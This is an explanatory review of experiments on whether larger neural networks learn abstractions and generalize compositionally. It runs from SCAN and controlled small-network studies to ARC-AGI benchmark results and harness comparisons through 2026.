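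Children seem to improve their own biases as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analyzed word lists on which parents had marked what their children could say, for 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

If each word a child heard always contributed the same amount of learning, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank found values between 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

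He then trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their values stayed close to 1. The networks improved steadily with more text, but earlier learning didn't make later words easier to learn. Frank thinks the children's results arise partly because their brains mature and partly because they learn to learn, using the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. Better control of speech may also contribute, since the data record what children say.

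If the reply about learned biases is right, a network would need to learn, from data, how to learn, and these networks showed no sign of doing so. But 24 million words is about a hundredth of the text after which induction heads usually appear. A network that already had induction heads might learn new words faster, and Frank's experiment couldn't test this.

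## Experiments that train networks of different sizes from scratch

By training small networks themselves, researchers can change the number of parameters, the training data or the layout while holding the other two fixed. This lets them isolate the effect of size, which comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, or chimpanzees with people, can't do. They also generate the data, so they know which cases a network has never encountered. These controls make such experiments the best available evidence about what causes a network to abstract. But the tasks are artificial and the networks tiny, so a result may not hold for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

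### Learning to jump twice

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. It consists of 20,910 short commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Each command has only one correct translation.

They trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, with one or two layers of 25 to 400 units. When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network translated 99.8 percent of them correctly. Even a network trained on just 4 percent of the commands got about 93 percent of new ones right. But almost every part of these test commands had also appeared in training, so the networks could succeed by combining familiar parts.

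Longer sequences were much harder. After training on commands that required up to 22 actions, the best network on this test, which had a single layer of 50 units, got only 20.8 percent right on commands that required 24 to 48. The network that did best across all the experiments had two layers of 200 units and scored 13.8 percent. Extra units didn't solve this problem, although even 400 units per layer is tiny by current standards.

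Another SCAN test is a version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The training data contain the verb "jump" only on its own, while verbs such as "walk" appear in every kind of command. Anyone who understands "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", but standard networks almost always get such commands wrong.

One early remedy was to build a bias into the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that a recurrent network did substantially better on SCAN when its design separated the arrangement of words from their meanings.

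Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got a standard transformer to succeed on the "jump" test by changing how it was trained. They used meta-learning, with word meanings that changed from one small practice problem to the next. In one problem, "jump" might mean what "walk" meant in another, so the network had to work out each meaning from a few example translations. Its error rate on the test was 0.22 percent, compared with 99.27 percent for the same transformer design with ordinary training.

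Another experiment compared a network with people on an invented language. If "dax" meant a red circle, for instance, "dax fep" might mean three red circles. After studying 14 examples, people gave the systematic answer 80.7 percent of the time, and the network did so 82.4 percent of the time. The network had about 1.4 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-2.

The network still failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and on new sentence structures in COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new problem resembles the practice problems, even if the commands are new. Practice therefore gave the network a skill that extra units had not, but only for the kind of generalization it had practiced.

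### Two meanings of "more data"

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues at Google (2020) tested whether a much larger training set would be enough. In *-CFQ, they trained transformers to turn English questions into database queries, using from about 10,000 to nearly 900,000 examples. Some tests used the same grammatical rules as the training questions but combined them differently. When the combinations differed only moderately, error rates were about ten times as high as on ordinary test questions, even with the largest training set. More data did keep reducing the errors, but every network was the same size, so the result doesn't show whether a larger one would have used the data better.

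Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, varied both size and data. They used plain fully connected networks, which have no attention mechanism and no special design for handling combinations. In their main experiment, each task mixes a few modules out of a fixed collection. A module is a grid of numbers Θ that transforms an input x, and the correct output is

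output = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

where z₁ and z₂ set the strength of each chosen module, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. The network receives x along with a description of the mixture. It trains on some mixtures and takes its test on others.

The networks got better at new mixtures as the number of different training tasks grew. With enough data, larger networks were also consistently better than smaller ones. This held whether the researchers described the mixture with numbers, words or examples, though some kinds of description needed a larger network. The researchers got the same results in a second set of tasks, choosing actions in a simple grid world.

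These results are the clearest support in this group of experiments for the idea that size helps. They are also a little surprising, because a larger network has more room to memorize the training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a general solution wins because it is so much simpler. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, but 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32. A network that memorizes has to store each combination separately. The researchers proved that a network can instead handle every combination, with an error of at most ε, using a number of units that grows in proportion to

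1/√ε + M

where M is the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 therefore no more than doubles the units. Like the approximation theorems, the proof shows only that such a network exists, so the evidence that training can find one comes from the experiments.

Success also depended on which combinations of modules the training data included. The networks generalized poorly if a module never appeared in training, or if the modules formed two groups that never mixed. A few very rare modules also hurt generalization, but a few very common ones did not.

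In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) seem to have found the opposite. They trained image-recognition networks to identify two properties of a picture, such as its color and which digit it shows. With ten colors and ten digits, for example, there are 100 combinations. If each color appears with only two digits in training, the network is trained on 20 combinations and tested on the other 80.

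In the simplest version, with three values for each property and two training combinations for each value, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy fell by 27 to 95 percent, though in every set of pictures it fell by only 3 to 17 percent for at least one property. The researchers then showed each value in just one combination and used four times as many pictures without adding combinations. Accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 percent lower. The procedure favored the networks, because the researchers picked the version of each network that did best on the test itself.

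Adding combinations helped much more:

- With fewer than 10 percent of the combinations in training, networks did no better than guessing on new ones.
- With 25 to 75 percent, they got 60 to 80 percent right.
- With more than 75 percent, accuracy passed 90 percent on most sets of pictures.

The two papers' findings are compatible because they added different kinds of data. Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, so their larger training sets were also more diverse. Uselis and colleagues added more pictures of the same few combinations. Both found that networks generalize when training covers enough of the possible combinations. But only Redhardt and colleagues tested how size affects networks trained from scratch, so the failures in Uselis and colleagues' experiments don't show that a larger network would fail too.

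It is less clear how many combinations are enough. In the module experiments, the number of training tasks a network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger collections required a smaller share. The picture networks needed most of the combinations. This may be partly because they had to learn what a color or a shape is from raw pixels, whereas the module networks received a complete description of each task.

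Uselis and colleagues also found a change inside the networks. With few combinations in training, the internal activity for a red 3 had no simple relation to the activity for other red things or other 3s. With many, it was close to a sum of one part for "red" and one part for "3". A network with this structure can work out the activity for a combination it has never encountered:

blue 3 = blue 7 − red 7 + red 3

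They proved that if the structure is perfect, two combinations for each value are enough to recognize all the others. But their networks developed this structure only after training on most of the combinations.

Developers can't count on a large part of the internet to contain enough examples of everything, because combinations of objects and properties multiply much faster than anyone can collect pictures. Uselis and colleagues checked LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, and found that plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur in it.

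### New words or new constructions

Later experiments found that diversity matters in other kinds of networks too. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on a fixed total number of pictures of colored shapes. The generators did better on new combinations of color and shape when the pictures covered more combinations, with fewer examples of each.

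*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why Lake and Baroni's network failed on certain sentence structures. In COGS, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as the object of a sentence, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Transformers usually fail this test but handle a familiar noun in a new position well, so some researchers concluded that they are inherently bad at handling new structures.

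Moisio and colleagues point out that the training data contain many different nouns but very few ways of building a noun phrase. Examples of only two kinds of noun phrase give a learner little evidence that the two should be treated alike. They made versions of the data with more constructions, along with over a hundred versions of SCAN. Generalization improved as the relevant kind of diversity increased, and the link was equally strong for words and for structures.

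Some networks may appear to generalize because the test problems are less new than they seem. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on chains of operations that transform strings. In a uniform version of the task, the networks learned the training chains but got 0 percent of new ones right. They did better with more diverse training, but accuracy also rose with the share of test chains that were equivalent to training chains, meaning roughly that different operations gave the same result.

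### Data that rule out shortcuts

Diverse data can still fail to teach a rule if an easier solution also fits the data. Ma and Anand (2026) studied this in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* by further training existing language models. Their experiment therefore doesn't start from random parameters, but it compares the effects of size and data on the same task.

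The model receives three pairs of colored grids, each showing a grid before and after the same transformation, and has to write a program that produces that change. Some two-step programs can be replaced by a single step. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Ma and Anand removed such programs from the training examples. They also chose grids on which skipping a step would change the result, since a symmetric grid may look the same with or without one of the steps.

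Both precautions were necessary. With 100 two-step examples chosen this way, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 18.3 percent of new two-step problems at least once in 64 attempts. It solved 6.9 percent if the grids allowed shortcuts, and less than 1 percent if the programs themselves did. The researchers repeated the main comparison with a smaller and a larger model:

| Two-step training examples | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
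|---|---|---|---|
| None, or ones not checked for shortcuts | 0 to 2.2% | 0 to 2.2% | 0 to 2.2% |
| 100 without shortcuts | 17.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| 250 without shortcuts | 29.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% |

Larger models did better, but the smallest model trained on 250 suitable examples beat the largest trained on 100. Without suitable examples, an eightfold increase in size made almost no difference. The smallest and largest models had only one training run each, so the exact gaps between sizes are uncertain. The skill was also narrow, since the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 2.2 percent of three-step problems after training on 250 two-step examples.

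### Swapping roles inside a network

A network that answers correctly may still have learned something other than the rule. To check, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks on the ABA and ABB patterns and then changed their internal activity. Written in syllables, a typical problem would be "ga ti ga wo fe". The first three syllables follow ABA, so the next should be "wo". After "ga ti ti wo fe", which starts with ABB, it should be "fe". The researchers used arbitrary tokens instead of syllables and drew new ones for each problem.

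The third syllable shows which rule applies, because it fills role A in one pattern and role B in the other. The intervention tries to swap these roles:

1. Run the network on 1,000 ABA problems and 1,000 ABB problems made from the same tokens, and record its activity at the third position.
2. Average the activity for each rule. This gives two lists of numbers, e_A for a third token in role A and e_B for one in role B. Since both sets use the same tokens, the averages should differ only in what the network represents about the rule.
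3. Give the network a new ABA problem, and at the third position change its activity z in every layer to

z − e_A + e_B

The input is still "ga ti ga wo fe", but if the network uses the role to choose its answer, it should now produce "fe" instead of "wo". The flip rate is the share of problems in which the answer changes to the one the other rule requires. A high flip rate is strong evidence of a symbol-like mechanism, because the same two lists work for tokens that were not used to compute them.

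A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network may have no general representation of the role or may have one in a form that this subtraction and addition can't change. A low rate is stronger evidence that the network has no general representation when the network also fails a behavioral test.

In a standard transformer with the same layout as the smallest GPT-2, Li and Webb traced the role to three attention heads in an early layer. Each attention head draws information from other positions. At the third token, these heads drew on the earlier token that matched it, which was the first in ABA problems and the second in ABB problems. Their output was similar for all problems with the same rule, whichever tokens appeared.

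The researchers then varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training problems | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always fill the same role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

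Networks trained on only 200 problems memorized them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is no surprise. The share of tokens tied to one role is more revealing. If "ga" always fills role A in training and "ti" always fills role B, a network can tell which rule applies just by recognizing the third syllable, without comparing it with the first two.

When every token was tied to a role in this way, accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind stayed close to perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent to near zero. Ordinary test scores would have shown no difference between these networks and the ones that had learned the rule. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that former A tokens filled role B and the other way around. Networks trained with 100 tokens, all tied to roles, could no longer find the right answer, but networks trained with 10,000 tokens still could, even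 when all of their tokens had been tied to roles. As with the syllable table, memorizing requires storing more when there are more tokens.

Two details make the fall in flip rate from 98 percent to near zero less clear-cut. The researchers measured those flip rates on the reversed problems, but the near-perfect accuracy is for familiar ones. They also appear to have used 100 tokens, and their other experiment found a flip rate of only 5 percent with that many tokens and no ties to roles. They don't explain the discrepancy. Still, the other experiment shows a similar gap between accuracy and flip rate, since networks trained with 100 tokens and two rules reached at least 95 percent accuracy on new problems with that flip rate of 5 percent.

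The results extend to a task with a different structure. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", because that word follows Bob's name. Li and Webb swapped the internal marker that links a name to its description and again counted how often the answer changed. It changed 100 percent of the time when tokens could serve as either names or descriptions, but 44 percent of the time when each token could serve as only one.

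### When a smaller network learns the rule sooner

Li and Webb compared two sizes of transformer, one with 86 million parameters and one with 530,000. They used just 50 tokens, which makes it easy for a model to rely on statistics about individual tokens.

The larger network reached 95 percent accuracy much earlier than the smaller one. When each network reached that accuracy, the larger one had a flip rate of 0 percent and the smaller one had a flip rate of 96.2 percent. The larger network developed the symbol-like mechanism only after about six and a half times as much training as it had needed to solve the task. The researchers think the smaller network was too small for the statistical solution and so had to learn the rule from the start.

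This is direct evidence that extra parameters can delay abstraction when the data allow a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they usually do. The comparison involves only one very simple task and two networks, which differed in both width and number of layers. With 500 or more tokens, the large network learned the rule and solved the task at about the same time.

The larger network's late change resembles grokking, a form of delayed generalization that Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early but fails on new ones until it has trained much longer on the same examples. Li and Webb's network, however, already handled new problems of the familiar kind before the late change, which was in the mechanism behind its answers.

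Researchers often attribute grokking to weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favors simpler solutions. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so it can't be the whole explanation for their result. Delayed generalization makes it risky to conclude that a network is too small, since the same network may succeed with more training. It also means that adding training computation and adding parameters can affect abstraction differently, though both count as scaling.

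### Built-in comparisons

A designer could build the comparison of tokens into a network so that the network doesn't have to learn it. The relational bottleneck, which Taylor Webb and several colleagues described in 2024, does this by giving part of the network the relations between items but not the items themselves.

For example, suppose a network first compares each pair of syllables and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

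| String | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wo fe wo | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wo fe fe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next part of the network receives only these numbers, so it can't memorize a table of syllables. "Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" give it identical input, so whatever it learns about one also applies to the other. This should greatly reduce the data it needs for tasks that depend on relations. However, it can't use facts about particular items, so a practical system needs another way to process those.

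The Abstractor, by Awni Altabaa and colleagues, builds this idea into the transformer. An ordinary attention head compares items and passes on information about the ones it selects. The Abstractor also compares items but passes on symbols that are independent of them. Li and Webb describe the attention heads they found in their transformers as a version of the Abstractor that emerged from training.

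They then tested how much of the transformer's design was necessary. One version gave each position its own connections in part of each layer, and another used the same projection for three separate functions of attention. Both had flip rates of 100 percent with 10,000 tokens. A third version, which replaced the usual way of comparing items, averaged about 90 percent. Finally, they trained a plain network with about 17 million parameters and no attention. Its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs.

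Neither attention nor a relational bottleneck is necessary for learning this rule if the data are diverse enough. This counts against Marcus's claim that a learner needs built-in variables, at least for patterns like ABA. Design still matters, because the plain network needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy and the transformer about 20,000. Redhardt and colleagues likewise found that transformers need fewer training tasks than plain networks. A good design reduces the training needed to abstract, which could matter a great deal when data are as limited as they are for a child.

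Li and Webb list several limits of their study. Their transformers reproduced only the first stage of a three-stage circuit that other researchers have found in large language models such as Llama. They don't know how the plain network carries out the rule, or whether the late change they observed occurs in large models, which train on a mixture of data and go through further stages of training.

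### Analogy does not always improve with size

To apply the pattern ABA to new syllables, a network must detect that two items match, but to make an analogy it must match one set of relations to another. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on tasks that separate the ability to make analogies from the ability to combine facts.

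Their task resembles learning about two families with the same family tree. The network learns, for example, that Ann is related to Ben in the same way that Cara is related to Dan. It also learns that Ann's counterpart in the other family is Cara, along with the counterparts of most other people. Then it has to name a counterpart that was missing from training, such as Ben's. It can work out that the answer is Dan only by using the relations. In another test, the network has to combine two known facts, such as how Ann is related to Ben and how Ben is related to Ed, to get from Ann to Ed.

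In the standard setting, with 20 people and a single-layer transformer, the network first learned the facts, then how to combine them, and only later how to complete analogies. Analogy also depended more on the data. The network never learned it when there were only 100 kinds of relation, or when the training data omitted 90 percent of the counterparts. Further training can also destroy an abstraction, since with 1,000 kinds of relation the network learned to complete analogies and then gradually lost the ability.

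Inside the successful networks, the two families had lined up. Each person is represented by a list of numbers, and one fixed list f led from a person in the first family to the matching person in the second:

Dan ≈ Ben + f

This is the same kind of arithmetic that let the picture networks work out a blue 3. Minegishi and colleagues measured the alignment by summing the squared distances between matching people, and the sum fell sharply before the network became good at analogies. They acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational, so it is weaker than evidence from a successful intervention.

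Larger networks were consistently better at combining facts, as Redhardt and colleagues also found. Analogy did not improve steadily with size. Networks whose layers represented each item with 64 numbers almost never learned it. Networks that used 128 or 256 numbers were more likely to learn it, but with 512 it became harder to learn again. Networks with more layers sometimes did worse than the single-layer network, and the families failed to line up in a network with four layers.

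Deeper networks had done poorly partly because of their training settings. Minegishi and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the parameters, for every size. When they tried other rates, deeper networks also became good at analogies. A similar adjustment might help the widest networks. The experiment therefore shows that enlarging a network without changing anything else can make it worse, but not that large networks are bad at analogy. It also shows why the effect of size is hard to isolate, since a learning rate that suits a small network may put a large one at a disadvantage.

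## Testing large models on problems they have not seen

Large language models are harder to test than the tiny networks in controlled experiments. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so testers who want problems it hasn't seen have to invent them and keep them secret. They also can't change a model's size while keeping everything else the same.

### Puzzles made of colored grids

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He later co-founded the ARC Prize foundation, which maintains the puzzles and publishes scores.

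Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after the same transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Here is a small example, with numbers standing for colors, 0 for black and slashes between rows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 2 2 2 / 0 0 0 / 5 5 5 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 3 3 3 / 0 0 0 |
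| Test | 0 0 0 / 8 0 0 / 0 0 6 | ? |

After the first example, a solver might think that the top row always turns to color 2 and the bottom row to color 5. The second example rules this out. The intended rule is that a colored cell spreads across its row, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 8 8 8 / 6 6 6. But a solver that receives the colors as numbers could also fill each row with the sum of its numbers. This gives the right answer here but would fail on a row with two colored cells.

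Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, but the rules share many concepts. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI is therefore largely a test of compositional generalization.

### From GPT-3 to o3

For several years, making language models larger hardly helped. The best entries in the first public contest, in 2020, mostly searched through combinations of hand-written operations for a program that fit the examples, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 percent in 2024, according to Chollet's post for ARC Prize. In early 2025 GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model yet, reached about 10 percent. All three models answered without writing out long reasoning.

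On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by o3, a model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7 percent within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Both runs used the same network, so the 12-point gain came from the extra computation at test time. OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public training puzzles. A different version of o3, released a few months later, scored about 53 percent.

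Others had already gained a lot from test-time computation without retraining the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists his result as 50 percent. GPT-4o's score of 5 percent came from a different set of puzzles, so the gain from searching was probably somewhat smaller than the difference between the two scores.

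ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the same models at several levels of reasoning, and their scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

### What Chollet predicted

Chollet had long argued that larger language models would gain skills without getting better at adapting to new problems. In his post on o3, he wrote that training a bigger version of the same design on more data would not be enough, and that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced o3's result. The scores up to then support him, since models without long reasoning had gained only about five points in four years.

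It is less clear what o3 implies for his wider skepticism about language models. He had recommended combining neural networks with an explicit search for programs, and he suspected that o3 was doing something similar in words. But o3 was still a language model and needed no separate symbolic system. Its success counts against the sufficiency claim as people would have stated it in 2023, when training a model to reason was a new method. Systems in 2026 already use that method, so the claim is now about enlarging models that already reason.

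Chollet also predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test that ARC Prize was preparing, even with heavy computation, while a smart person could score over 95 percent without training. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the released version of o3 scored under 3 percent. But in July 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5 percent.

The best entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize said that new ideas were still needed.

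### Passing with small networks

A year later, four teams in the ARC Prize 2026 contest reached the target, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets that target at 85 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, within strict computing limits. Entrants could not use the internet, which ruled out models like GPT and Claude, according to ARC Prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent in the results released on December 4.

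One of the top systems allows an unusually good comparison with GPT-3. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model with 176 billion parameters, almost as many as GPT-3. To fit it onto four graphics processors, the system removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest in three-bit numbers. Several copies of the model then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step revised their answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, while GPT-3 had scored zero on an easier test, a difference that the number of parameters can't explain.

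The score came from many complementary choices in design, training and the use of computing time, and Frieder found no decisive new idea among them.

Much smaller networks also do surprisingly well. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. The model scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde got 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

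| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 7 million | About 45% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 27 billion | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Frieder's system (2026) | 176 billion before removals | – | 87.22% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The smallest networks can do nothing except solve these puzzles. Vakde's transformer trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it has to solve, with only the answers hidden. This is a legitimate way to learn a new rule, but it differs from what a general model does when it reads a puzzle for the first time.

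A program can solve some of the puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic system in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that searches for the shortest program that fits the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 percent, compared with 24 percent for the neural system alone. The two evidently solved partly different puzzles, which gives some support for combining the approaches.

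High scores may also reflect preparation for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, argues that models' reasoning is still limited by the knowledge their training covered, and that this leads to new forms of contamination. In one case, a model's written reasoning used ARC-AGI's color names correctly even though its input contained only numbers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the rising scores to developers optimizing for the test. Keeping the test puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. The controlled experiments found that this kind of practice can teach an abstraction that works for similar problems but fails on others.

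### Larger and smaller models from one developer

Comparing models from the same company removes some differences, but ARC Prize's results show no single pattern. Anthropic's models rank in the expected order on ARC-AGI-2, where Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 percent, Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 and Opus 5.5 scored 93.3. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, though Haiku is its small model and Opus its large one.

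DeepSeek's models show no such effect. V4 Flash scored 61.4 percent at the end of July, and the larger V4 Pro scored 61.3 percent two weeks later. By October a newer version of Flash had reached 78.1 percent. Thinking Machines' Inkling Small scored 40.1 percent in July, while the full Inkling had scored 36.5 percent earlier that month.

Comparing a company's large and small models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the company may give them different training data, different amounts of reinforcement learning or different limits on reasoning. Small models also often learn from the output of large ones. A small model's high score can then depend on a larger network, so the results may understate how much size contributes. Only an experiment that trains models of several sizes in the same way, without using a larger model's output, could settle this.

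### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with short video games. A player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take when they first play. A model gets 100 percent if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The official scores come from hidden games, which models can't have memorized.

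The best score by a model at launch was 0.51 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1 percent. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort with each, and the table gives the score and the total cost:

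| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

All of these runs used the same trained network. More reasoning added 24 points with the standard harness and almost nothing with the other. It also made the whole test cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions to finish the games.

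The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The harness contained no information about the games. It let the model keep its reasoning between moves, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would struggle too. The harness also can't explain Astra's lead over earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested the same two features on GPT-5.6. Without them, GPT-5.6 scored 13.33 percent on the public games. Tripling that gives about 40 percent, well below what Astra scored without the features.

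Some harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and run it to plan moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35 percent on the public games, with no change to its parameters. The researchers reran games that had gone badly, this time with a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. Even so, the method of forming and testing hypotheses, which people had written into the harness, made a very large difference. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 could find the right rules when the harness made it look for them, but weaker evidence that it could do so by itself.

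Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. A model's training on trillions of tokens gives it far more experience than a child has, but after that training, Astra learned unfamiliar games from less experience than most people needed.

Later models scored higher. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with preserved reasoning and 70.3 percent with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2 percent, according to Faisal. Frieder's offline system scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard using a single graphics processor. Before these results, Lukas Donkers, who designed games for ARC-AGI-3, had said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't mean a system was AGI. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing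 new ideas.

### The symbols in Astra's notes

ARC Prize reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game. In a game with a rotating hub, for instance, its notes recorded the level, the direction of the hub and the length of each moving part.

Gary Marcus has argued since his work with infants that minds need symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic models. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and that nobody knew. He expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check, and was disappointed that so little was known about how the system works.

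The notes support his view that symbols are useful for this kind of problem. They provide less support for his older claim that a learner needs built-in variables, because Astra may have learned to write such notes in training, and outsiders can't tell without knowing its design. The symbols in the model's text also need not exist in the same form inside the network, just as the symbols a person writes when solving an equation need not exist in that form in the brain. Finding out whether a network handles roles and fillers separately would require studying its internal activity.

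### Changing familiar problems

A tester can also take a problem that models solve and alter it in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the analogy problems tested. In one kind of problem, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is "i j k m".

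Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated such problems with scrambled alphabets in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). If the alphabet begins m, d, q, t, a, k, and "m d q t" becomes "m d q a", then "d q t a" should become "d q t k". A solver that used the ordinary alphabet would answer "d q t b". People did about as well as before, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply.

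Lewis and Mitchell then altered other problems from the original study. In puzzles made of number grids, the GPT models did worse when the missing entry was no longer in the bottom right corner, but replacing the digits with symbols made little difference. When the task was to match stories with the same underlying plot, the order of the answer choices affected the models but not people.

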